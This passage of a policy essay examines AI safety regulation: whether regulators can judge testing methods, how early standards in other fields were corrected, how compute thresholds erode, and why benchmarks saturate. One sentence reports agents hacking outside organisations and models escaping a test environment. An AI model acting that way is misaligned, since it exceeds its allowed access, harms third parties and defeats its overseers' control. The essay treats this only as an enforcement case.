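The proposal depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge whether a method is adequate. If they can't, leaving methods open amounts to self-regulation. Schuett and colleagues consider it "significantly easier" to assess a safety practice than to specify one, and believe that regulators already have some of the expertise or soon will. Where regulators lack it, they can consult independent specialists.

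Another part of the same chapter gives reason to doubt this. To find out what a model can do, testers have to prompt it well, give it tools and train it further. Schuett and colleagues argue that outsiders shouldn't dictate the method because a developer's own staff are uniquely placed to do this for their models. But when a model fails a test, a regulator needs to know whether the model was incapable or the testers didn't try hard enough. Judging that takes much of the expertise that, on their argument, only the developer has.

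Even honest reports can mislead when developers test in different ways. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. One developer allows a single attempt per test and reports a success rate of 5 percent. Another tests an identical model but allows 50 attempts, counts the test as a success if any of them works, and reports 92 percent. A regulator who sees only these two figures will conclude that the second model is far more dangerous.

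GovAI, where most of Schuett's co-authors worked, has since found a similar problem in practice. Its paper *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concludes that EU requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and report biological risks. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and evaluations less consistently cover programmes that give selected users special access. This makes it harder to tell whether a provider has assessed the risks adequately.

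Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that safety claims depend on decisions that developers don't have to disclose as decisions, such as when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result. She proposes a public classification of these choices that would make them visible without forcing companies to make particular ones.

Both analyses show that current reports give regulators a poor basis for judging adequacy, but not that regulators can't judge it. Detailed reporting rules, which Schuett and colleagues already favour, would help. In the example above, if developers had to disclose the number of attempts, regulators would see that the two models were the same, and each developer could still test as it liked.

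Regulators could also rely less on reports. The AI Office can run its own evaluations, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on "embedded evaluations" of the riskiest models. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Outside specialists could also help, but the Commission has been consulting on who should qualify, as its report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* shows.

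The proposal assumes that regulators are better at judging methods than at writing them. That may well be true, but they may still not judge them well enough. The assumption is currently most believable for management duties, such as having someone independent check the risk assessment, and least believable for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Those claims matter most, because a developer can use them to justify releasing a model without extra safeguards.

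### The price of an open method

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that goals give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce, because officials have to judge each case. Broad laws can leave even their scope in doubt. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the AI Act covered models that escaped from a test environment. More detail might not have helped, because a precise rule about tests before release could have missed an escape during testing.

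A common compromise is to require methods that reflect the "state of the art". The AI Act uses this phrase for evaluations of the riskiest models. Legislators don't have to amend the wording when methods improve, and a developer can't defend an outdated test by showing that it was once the best available.

An auditor, however, still has to find out what the state of the art is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that requirements must either keep pace with the technology or stay abstract, and that abstract phrases like "state of the art" give users and auditors little guidance. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention false answers from AI systems. It sets a general requirement for organisations to define and document how they check their systems, so two auditors could reasonably expect different things.

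Three of the paper's contributors, including its lead author, disclose that they work for the company that sells the more prescriptive AIUC-1. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution about the remedy they prefer, but the problem is real. A regulator could reduce it by regularly publishing examples of methods it considers up to date, though those examples could then become a de facto standard.

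Developers may also fill in the detail that the rules leave out by copying one another. Suppose a regulator has accepted one company's testing method. A second company can copy it and expect the regulator to accept it again. If the second company uses a better method of its own, it estimates a 20 percent chance that the regulator will object and delay the release, which would cost it €50 million. That is an expected loss of €10 million, so the company has reason to try the new method only if it expects to gain more than that, however much the public would benefit. If every company reasons this way, they all end up using the first method, although no rule requires it.

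This kind of lock-in is easier to reverse in one respect, because a regulator can announce, without reconvening a committee, that it will accept something else. But an informal custom has no scheduled review, so nobody has to check whether it still works. It may also affect companies that never agreed to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, yet GovAI notes that the code informs how the Commission assesses companies that comply in other ways.

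Some of the detail is being published. One measure in the code requires providers to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is a vague phrase. The Commission's October report sets priorities for carrying out this measure and two related ones, and adds a detailed checklist for dividing up responsibilities. Outsiders can read and object to the checklist, which they can't do with an unwritten custom.

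Schuett and colleagues expect requirements to become more specific over time, but they don't say what evidence should trigger the change. Cihon suggests regular expert surveys on which practices are mature enough, and these could provide that evidence. Without a test like this, a regulator may add detail simply because a method has become familiar. Requirements can also become less specific. US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards broader goals from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing serious accidents.

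### Where the four positions divide

Advocates of waiting, of early standards and of open methods agree that AI safety science is immature, and critics of industry influence could accept that too. Much of their disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

- Did early safety standards hold back later progress in other fields? If they usually did, the case for waiting is stronger. If methods kept improving after a standard appeared, fear of lock-in is a weaker reason for delay.
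- How fast does AI safety practice age? A named test that is useless within a year makes a poor rule, but the answer could differ for each practice.
- Does revision work? The longer standards bodies take to correct a failing standard, the better open methods look, provided that regulators can judge them.
- Do companies weaken standards that are easy to revise? If they do, quick revision solves one problem by creating another. Open methods would be vulnerable too, because a developer can change its own method more easily than a committee can change a standard.

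## What early safety standards did to later progress in other fields

Four well-documented American cases provide some evidence on whether early safety standards hold back later progress: limits on chemicals in workplace air, pollution controls at power stations, password rules, and emergency treatment for sepsis. In each case, people agreed on a practice and later found that part of it was inadequate, useless or badly aimed. The speed of correction varied widely. Most of the workplace limits have not changed in 55 years, while a committee voted to change the sepsis treatment less than three months after a large trial cast doubt on it.

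### Workplace exposure limits

A 1970 law gave the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) two years to adopt existing standards without the usual rulemaking. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 limits on chemicals in workplace air from a 1968 list by a private scientific association, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, and about 25 more from the national standards association. Congress wanted quick protection against the worst dangers and expected OSHA to keep improving the limits, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a request for public advice on how to replace those limits.

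The 1971 limits dealt largely with the immediate effects of exposure. Later research found chronic illness at lower concentrations. ACGIH revised its own list regularly, but the copy in federal law stayed the same.

OSHA tried to catch up in 1989, using ACGIH's latest list to decide which substances to consider. In a single rule, it lowered 212 limits, about half of those in its tables, and set limits for 164 substances that had none. It estimated that more than 4.5 million workers were exposed to concentrations above the limits and that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

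Industry groups and unions sued, the unions partly because they thought several of the new limits were too lax. They challenged only 23 of the 428 limits that OSHA had considered, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. Although OSHA had discussed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms, the court found that OSHA had not estimated the risk from individual substances, explained why the evidence supported each limit, or shown that each affected industry could comply.

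The 1989 rule had a fallback clause, so the old limits came back into force. OSHA wrote in *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that restored them, that it still considered many of them outdated and not protective enough.

OSHA adopted the old limits in 1971 without having to prove that each was necessary or achievable, a test the new limits failed. In 1980, in a case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that OSHA had to show a significant risk at the existing limit before it could set a lower one. An untested limit from 1968 therefore stays in force until somebody makes a full case against it.

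OSHA tried again in 1995 with a much smaller list. It started with 60 priority substances, narrowed them to 20 and then to seven, studied those for several years, and changed none of the limits. Companies had already voluntarily reduced exposure to some of the seven, and OSHA decided that the necessary analysis for others would take too much of its staff and budget. Almost everyone at its 1996 meeting with industry and labour agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's plan.

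In 2015, 95 percent of OSHA's exposure limits had not changed since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015), an article in a trade magazine for safety professionals. By OSHA's own count, it has set new limits through its full procedure for only 16 substances since 1970. At that pace, it would need more than a thousand years to revise the 400 limits it took from ACGIH.

Employers can follow stricter limits than OSHA's. OSHA publishes newer recommendations alongside its own limits and advises employers to consider them, and many large companies have internal limits. But in a survey of subscribers to the safety magazine ISHN, 85 percent used OSHA's limits, 35 percent used ACGIH's, and 24 percent used their own company's. These subscribers are probably more careful than average, so OSHA's outdated limits may have even more influence at other workplaces.

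States that run their own workplace safety programmes can also set stricter limits than the federal ones, and some kept the 1989 limits after the federal rule was overturned. Among these states, California has the most extensive list of limits, but some of them are outdated too. In November 2026 it proposed a much lower limit for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. *California Proposes Much Lower Worker Exposure Limit for Cancer-Causing TCE* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports a state board's estimate that the change would cut workers' lifetime risk of cancer from 106 in 1,000 to one in 1,000. OSHA generally treats a risk of one death in 1,000 workers as clearly significant.

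If OSHA's 1989 estimate was right and nothing else had changed, the court's decision would have led to more than 20,000 deaths by now. The real number is probably lower, since companies reduced some exposures without a new rule. Waiting for better evidence in 1971 might not have made workers safer, because at the rate OSHA has worked since, most of the 400 substances would probably have no federal limit today. Adopting the limits early gave workers some protection, and the harm came from a procedure that made them easy to adopt but extremely hard to change.

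### Power-station scrubbers

Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 required most new coal-fired power stations in the United States to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust. The scrubbers had to remove 90 percent of the gas, or 70 percent if a station's emissions were very low. Congress could have limited emissions and let each station choose a method, but many would have switched to low-sulphur coal, most of which came from remote parts of the West. Legislators wanted to protect mining jobs in states with high-sulphur coal, so the rule deliberately entrenched that industry along with the scrubber.

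The 1990 Clean Air Act repealed the 90 percent requirement and introduced tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest stations needed a permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. A station that removed more than it had to could sell its spare permits, which it could not do under the old rule.

The economist David Popp used this change to test whether requiring a technology redirects innovation. His working paper, *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001), became a journal article in 2003. It combined data on 180 scrubbers installed between 1972 and 1997, including their running costs and the share of sulphur dioxide they removed, with a count of US patents for controlling sulphur dioxide since 1900.

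Popp then estimated how much patented knowledge was available when each scrubber was installed. A new invention takes time to spread and later becomes obsolete, so he gave each patent a weight that rose and then fell. After *s* years the weight was:

e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s* + 1)))

A patent's weight was 0.22 in the year it was granted, peaked at 0.48 after four years, and fell to 0.13 after twenty. Popp compared this stock of knowledge with the scrubbers' performance, adjusting for differences such as the price of low-sulphur coal and local emission limits. Because regulations affect both patents and scrubbers, he used the level of knowledge predicted from policies and prices instead of the raw figure.

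| Effect four years after a patent | Patents from before the 1990 Act | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share of sulphur dioxide removed, per patent | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| The same, for an average year's patents (about 70) | 0.02 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |
| Saving in a station's annual running costs, per patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |

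Before 1990, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly increased the share of sulfur dioxide they removed. In the 1990s they did both. Forty-four percent of the scrubbers that stations installed under the 1977 rules removed exactly 90 percent of the gas, and only 17 percent removed more, while 73 percent of those from the 1990s removed at least 95 percent. A scrubber that removes 95 percent of the gas lets out half as much as one that removes 90 percent.

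The older patents made almost no difference to removal, even when Popp assumed that inventions spread so slowly that a patent had its greatest effect after 17 years. He tested this because inventors might have already found better methods in the 1970s that stations had no reason to use until 1990.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only 26 of the scrubbers date from the 1990s, and patents vary widely in value. Stations could also choose other methods by then, so the ones that still bought scrubbers may have had the most to gain from efficient equipment. Popp adjusted for coal prices and for the sulphur content each scrubber was designed to handle, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

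The scrubber requirement didn't stop innovation. Patents for sulphur dioxide controls were more common before 1990 than after. A review co-written by David Hounshell found that in Japan, Germany and the United States, innovation in controls for nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power stations, began only after governments imposed strict rules. Waiting for better methods before setting a requirement may mean that nobody develops them.

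The greater worry for AI safety is how standards affect the direction of research. If a rule requires developers to run a particular test, they have a reason to make the test cheaper, but no reason to make it better at detecting dangers. Popp also mentions, but doesn't test, the possibility that companies avoid inventing better controls because regulators might then require them.

The 1977 amendments also set a more open-ended requirement for some large new sources of pollution, which had to use the "best available control technology", a phrase much like the "state of the art" in the EU's AI Act. At first, the federal Environmental Protection Agency let states decide how to weigh pollution against cost, and an applicant could reject a slightly better technology because it cost much more or threatened local jobs. In 1987, although the wording of the law hadn't changed, the agency told applicants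 to start with the most stringent technology available and reject it only if it was infeasible.

### Password rules

Password guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also turned out to be partly wrong. Many organisations drew on its 2004 guidelines when they told people to mix letters, numbers and symbols and to change their passwords regularly. Bill Burr, who wrote the advice, later said that he regretted much of it and had found little data on real passwords to work from.

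Better data came from stolen password files and universities. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina examined old accounts whose owners had to change their passwords every three months. They found that someone who knew a previous password could often work out its replacement, because people made small, predictable changes.

NIST reversed its advice in 2017. Under its new guidelines, organisations should not require regular password changes, but must require a change if there is evidence of compromise. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and then make a simple change such as increasing a number. It also advised against requiring particular mixtures of character types.

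In NIST's guidelines, "should not" is a recommendation and "shall not" is a prohibition. The 2024 draft of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* prohibited both practices, and the final version followed in July 2025 (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, *Digital Identity Guidelines*). NIST took 13 years to withdraw its original advice and another eight to prohibit the practices it had encouraged.

Rules based on the old thinking lasted longer elsewhere. The payment card industry's security standard, which businesses follow under their contracts with banks and card companies, kept a general requirement to change passwords every 90 days until a 2022 revision offered alternatives. In the same year, the White House told federal agencies to remove rules requiring special characters and regular password changes, five years after NIST had advised against them. In *If your organisation still requires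 users to change passwords periodically*, the blogger jpluimers (2025) recommended publicly shaming organisations that still require regular changes.

NIST could revise its own document without consulting these organisations, but it couldn't change the requirements they had copied from it. An AI standards body would have the same problem once customers, insurers and auditors had copied its tests into their own requirements. Even if it corrected a test promptly, the correction would help only those who still checked the original standard.

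The harm done by the old password advice is hard to estimate. It wasted people's time and probably led to weaker passwords, but it didn't stop anyone from inventing other ways to log in. Organisations could adopt hardware keys or phone codes while their password rules remained out of date, so lock-in of one safety practice doesn't necessarily hold back a whole field.

### Sepsis care

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit published a trial of a sepsis treatment called "early goal-directed therapy". For six hours, emergency doctors used fluids, drugs and blood transfusions to bring patients' blood pressure, oxygen levels and other measurements to set targets, guided partly by readings from a catheter in a large central vein. Mortality was 30.5 percent, compared with 46.5 percent under standard care. According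 to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, the size of this effect led doctors to adopt the treatment quickly. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international effort to improve care, included the treatment in its 2004 guidelines.

Three larger trials tested the treatment again in 2014 and 2015: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE mainly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in the United Kingdom. None found that it saved more lives than usual hospital care at the time, which had improved since 2001, with earlier antibiotics and fluids. Prompt treatment may therefore still help, but the full protocol, including the catheter readings, added no measurable benefit to it.

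By then the treatment was part of a quality measure, a list of steps hospitals can use to assess their care. Henry Ford Hospital had developed the measure, and the National Quality Forum (NQF), which endorses such measures in the United States, had approved it. Less than three months after the ProCESS results appeared in March 2014, an NQF committee voted by the narrowest margin to remove the catheter readings. Henry Ford objected that it had designed the measure as an integrated procedure for a condition that had killed almost half of patients. Its experts knew the treatment well, but they were also defending a method their own hospital had made famous.

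The committee then reached a compromise that made the catheter optional and let doctors reassess patients in other ways. In October 2015 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began requiring hospitals to report how well they followed a sepsis measure called SEP-1. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* lists its requirements:

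| Element | Status in SEP-1 from October 2015 |
|---|---|
| Measuring lactate, a chemical sign of poor circulation | Required within three hours; repeat within six if the first result is high |
| Blood cultures and broad-spectrum antibiotics | Required within three hours |
| At least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight | Required within three hours for patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate |
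| Drugs to raise blood pressure, and a documented reassessment of the patient | Required within six hours for patients in septic shock |
| Readings from a central venous catheter | Optional, because doctors may reassess the patient by other means |

SEP-1 therefore dropped the compulsory catheter readings but kept the antibiotics, the fixed amount of fluid and the lactate tests. In NQF's *CSAC Memo* (2017), the developer argued that the measure was consistent with the trials because it did not require an invasive method. Critics also worried that fixed deadlines would lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who didn't need them, give some patients too much fluid, or overlook other serious illnesses. MDedge, a medical news site, criticised the all-or-nothing scoring, under which a hospital gets no credit for a patient if it misses a single step.

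Some evidence supports the wider approach. *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis*, the plan for a later trial, cites many observational studies in which hospitals that followed sepsis checklists more closely had lower mortality. The steps may work, or better-run hospitals may be better at both completing checklists and treating patients. The voluntary guidelines, which had new editions in 2008, 2013, 2017 and 2021, changed more often than the measure's main requirements.

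The committee voted quickly, but the error was slow to come to light. Thirteen years passed between the Rivers trial and the first of the three larger trials, and the guidelines recommended the protocol for ten of those years. Researchers could still test it because many hospitals hadn't adopted it in full. If the government had required every hospital to use it in 2004, researchers would have had no usual care to compare it with.

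### Standards and innovation more broadly

Four cases can't show what standards usually do, so some researchers have looked for patterns across whole economies. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) linked formal standards to more efficient innovation in uncertain markets and regulation to less efficient innovation there. It found the reverse in settled markets. Efficiency here means roughly how much companies achieve for what they spend.

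Blind and colleagues link this pattern to two problems. When a market is uncertain, regulators know much less than companies and are more likely to write rules that misdirect research. In a settled market, regulators can catch up, and the greater danger is that established companies shape standards to protect themselves.

AI markets are highly uncertain, so this result favours early standards, provided that governments don't turn them into detailed regulation. But scrubber makers also became more efficient under the 90 percent rule, in the sense of lower costs, and their inventions made the air hardly any cleaner. An AI standard could likewise help companies develop products cheaply without making those products safer.

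Other findings also favour standards. Knut Blind's *Standards and innovation* (2022), a review for ISO, reports that about half of the companies in a British survey used standards as a source of information for innovation. Europe's early agreement on the GSM standard for mobile phones helped networks spread and encouraged companies to develop further products. The evidence on quality management standards is less favourable. Some studies found that ISO 9001, the best known of these, slowed the development of new products, while almost half found no effect on product innovation.

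Whether a standard is national or international may also matter. Blind and Münch (2024), in *The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy*, compared 26 rich countries from 1998 to 2018. International standards were associated with more research spending and more patents, while national standards were associated with fewer patents. If these relationships are causal, separate national AI standards would be riskier for innovation than a shared international one. But countries with inventive companies also take part in more international standard-setting, so innovation could be the cause rather than the effect.

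Patent counts can mislead too. Blind and Münch found that deregulation was associated with more patents but not with more research. They suspect that companies that lost regulatory protection used patents instead to keep competitors out. Popp's study is more informative on this point because he checked whether patents made any difference to working scrubbers.

### Remembered failures and forgotten updates

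People write about standards that fail spectacularly, but rarely about committees that notice a problem and revise a paragraph in a new edition. A collection of well-known cases will therefore make lock-in look more common than it is.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety standards become badly outdated and stay in use, while committees update the other 950 in time. If researchers write case studies of 40 percent of the failures and 1 percent of the rest, they will publish about 20 on failures and nine or ten on successes. Someone who read them all would conclude that two-thirds of standards fail, when only 5 percent do.

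A standard can remain a famous example of failure without strong evidence that it failed. Blind's review for ISO calls the Dvorak keyboard "notoriously faster" than QWERTY, and the Innovation Research Caucus presents QWERTY as a classic example of a poor standard that survived, though the evidence that QWERTY slowed typists much is weak. Routine maintenance of standards attracts less attention. For example, NIST retires cryptographic standards on planned dates, and medical researchers have studied how long clinical guidelines stay valid.

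There is also a bias in the other direction, because when a standard stops people from trying a better method, nobody learns what they missed and there is no failure to write about. Blind notes that the effect of standards that reduce variety is hard to judge because researchers can't observe what would have happened without them. He suggests randomised trials in which some companies adopt a standard and others don't.

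The Innovation Research Caucus found that research on standards is also concentrated in mature industries. The question that matters most for AI, how the timing of standards affects innovation, has had even less attention. According to *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation*, many writers have warned about setting standards too early or too late, but nobody had studied the effect of timing systematically.

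One way to avoid relying on a handful of memorable failures is to examine every standard that an institution issued at a particular time. OSHA's tables make this possible, and 95 percent of the limits in them had not been revised 44 years later. Not all of those limits were wrong, but the figure shows a serious problem at OSHA. Because OSHA is only one agency and has an unusually demanding procedure, the figure can't provide a rate for standards in general.

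CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has compared standard-setting across industries, recommends that NIST support facilities to monitor whether AI standards work. If these facilities published results for every standard, including those that worked, later researchers wouldn't have to rely on the cases people happened to remember.

### What made some corrections quick and others slow

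| Practice | When there was good evidence for a change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace exposure limits | By 1989 for 212 existing limits | A court blocked the revision in 1992, and most of the 1971 limits remain |
| 90 percent scrubber rule | During the 1980s, as removal rates levelled off | Congress repealed it in 1990 |
| Regular password changes | By 2010 | NIST advised against them in 2017 and banned them in its 2025 guidelines, while other bodies kept them for longer |
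| Catheter readings in sepsis care | March 2014 | A committee voted against requiring them in less than three months, then made them optional |

Copying a standard into law seems to slow its correction. The best evidence is the 1968 ACGIH list of chemical exposure limits, which OSHA copied into federal law. ACGIH revised its own list regularly, while OSHA's limits hardly changed. This comparison is much more informative than one between passwords and pollution, because it concerns the same chemicals and medical evidence.

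OSHA had adopted the limits from one edition and could not simply switch to the next. A law that referred to the latest edition would have avoided the delay, but it would also have let a private association change employers' legal duties. ACGIH opposes using its limits as legal standards without further analysis, because it bases them only on health and not on whether employers can afford or achieve them.

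How much officials have to prove before changing a standard may matter more than whether it is legally binding. SEP-1 was a federal requirement, yet it began without compulsory catheter readings, so legal force can't be the whole explanation. The trial results came out before the measure took effect, and officials could change it without an act of Congress. Changing the scrubber rule required new legislation, and OSHA had to satisfy a court about every chemical.

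The type of evidence also mattered. Three large sepsis trials tested the same question and had the same result. OSHA had to combine studies of animals and workers for hundreds of chemicals, then choose an exact exposure limit for each. AI evaluations can produce clear evidence that a test has missed a particular ability, but evidence about how much risk remains is usually more like OSHA's.

Who pays for the correction may be just as important. Dropping password changes and catheter readings saved organisations money and effort, and power companies welcomed more choice about how to cut emissions. Lower exposure limits would have required employers to buy equipment or change their processes. This was also the correction that stalled, so the four cases can't separate the effect of the law from that of cost. Developers will probably support removing a pointless AI test. They have less reason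 to support replacing a cheap test that misses dangers with an expensive one that finds them, so an AI standard that is too lax is likely to last longer than one that is too strict.

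## How quickly AI safety practices go out of date

Parts of an AI safety rule can become outdated within months, whereas the chemical exposure limits that OSHA copied in 1971 took years to look outdated. Compute thresholds and named tests become less useful as models improve, but a duty to report incidents or admit outside reviewers depends much less on what the models can do.

### Compute thresholds

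Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times as high, 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Both laws rely on computation because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. European legislators wanted to cover models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, and in 2023 few models had used more than 10^25 operations. California chose the higher figure to confine its law to a handful of developers.

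Neither number came from measuring how much computation makes a model dangerous. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) similarly criticized Anthropic's first safety framework for defining a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without rigorously justifying the figures. Such numbers are hard to update because nobody can check whether the original reasoning still holds.

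The threshold in California's SB 53, 10^26 training operations, already missed some leading models in the law's first year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Vladimir Nesov replied that the largest Claude models could still exceed the threshold, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

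SB 53 would still cover Anthropic as a company if any of its models exceeded 10^26. But the law requires a framework only for a developer's "frontier models", so Anthropic's smaller models fall outside that duty however capable they are.

Outsiders could not easily have discovered this. Kaplan said public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable AI models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no figure for training computation.

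### How fast a threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* in this way:

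*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the training methods. *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The compute needed will fall below even the EU's threshold after 15 months. These figures depend heavily on the estimated rate, which Ho and colleagues put anywhere from 1 (no gain) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an earlier figure of three.

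| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-fold (no gain) | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The calculation assumes that past progress continues, that the developer has access to the latest methods, and that benchmark scores track the dangerous capability. It also assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a threshold might erode quickly at first, then more slowly as the required computation falls.

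In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's final training run doesn't reflect all the computation behind it, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their analysis. For the same reason, a distilled model can stay below a legal compute threshold while getting much of its ability from a model above it, unless the law also counts the larger model's computation.

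On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, better methods alone add about 0.3 units a year at a fixed amount of computation. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.05 units, so a developer that always stayed just under a computation threshold could make that much progress in about three and a half years.

### Thresholds as a rough filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify the few developers that regulators should examine, and that somebody else can then work out which models are dangerous. On this view, some errors are acceptable as long as the threshold catches most of what matters.

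The reply is good when the law applies the filter to companies. Suppose a developer has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and nine with 5 × 10^25. Regulators would see only one of the ten under a law that covers models above 10^26, but all ten under a law that covers every model from a developer that has ever crossed that line. The seven models with the highest estimates in Our World in Data's chart all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. A company-wide rule would therefore catch those developers for now, but it would miss a newcomer whose only model was small, efficient and dangerous.

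Legislators could catch newer, more efficient models by setting the threshold well below the level that worries them. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, each tenfold reduction keeps the threshold useful for about 15 more months. A threshold set a hundred times lower would last about two and a half years, but it would cover many harmless models from the start.

A fixed threshold for training computation would cover more developers every year. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a developer that now uses 10^24 operations and keeps pace would cross 10^25 in about 19 months. Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the price of a fixed amount by nearly three-quarters in five years. The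 investor David Sacks has objected on these grounds to a federal bill, reportedly drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

A fixed threshold can become too strict and too lax at once, covering more and more ordinary models while missing efficient dangerous ones. Raising it spares the ordinary models but misses more of the dangerous ones. The extra coverage matters more when it brings heavier duties. A short notice to a regulator costs a startup little, while a full programme of dangerous-capability tests could cost it a great deal. A rough threshold is easiest to defend when it triggers only light duties and officials can add models that it misses.

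OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing shared limits partly on pretraining loss instead, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. A limit based on loss should go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because a more efficient training method lowers the loss. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore make the finished model more dangerous without changing its pretraining loss.

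### Tests that every model passes

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions from many disciplines. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable used tools, which accounts for some of the improvement. Still, a committee that chose this exam in early 2025 and took the usual three years to write an international standard around it would have had more than a year of drafting left in November 2026.

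Tests of dangerous capabilities, which the exam doesn't measure, can become too easy in the same way. The UK institute AISI estimated that an expert would need more than ten hours to complete "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in at least one of ten attempts. AISI can still use the simulation to measure how reliably later models succeed, but once they succeed every time, it won't show which of them could attack a better-defended network.

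The statistical model behind Ho and colleagues' scale helps explain why. It predicts a model's score from its capability *C*, the test's difficulty *D*, and a number *α* for how sharply scores rise as models improve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose *α* is 4. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in Ho and colleagues' data, so each row below is about eleven months of progress:

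| Capability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 1.0 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% |

If models become able to carry out a serious attack somewhere between the last two rows, a regulator couldn't reliably tell the safe model from the dangerous one. On a test of 100 questions, the safe model would get a perfect score about one time in six, and the dangerous one would make at least one mistake about one time in five. Yet the dangerous model is as far ahead of the safe one as a model scoring 88 percent is ahead of one scoring 50 percent. Mistakes in the answer key would make the two even harder to tell apart.

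A harder test helps for a while, but one that is much too hard is just as uninformative, because every model scores near zero. With these numbers, leading models would score between 10 and 90 percent for about two years. This fits Ho and colleagues' observation that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

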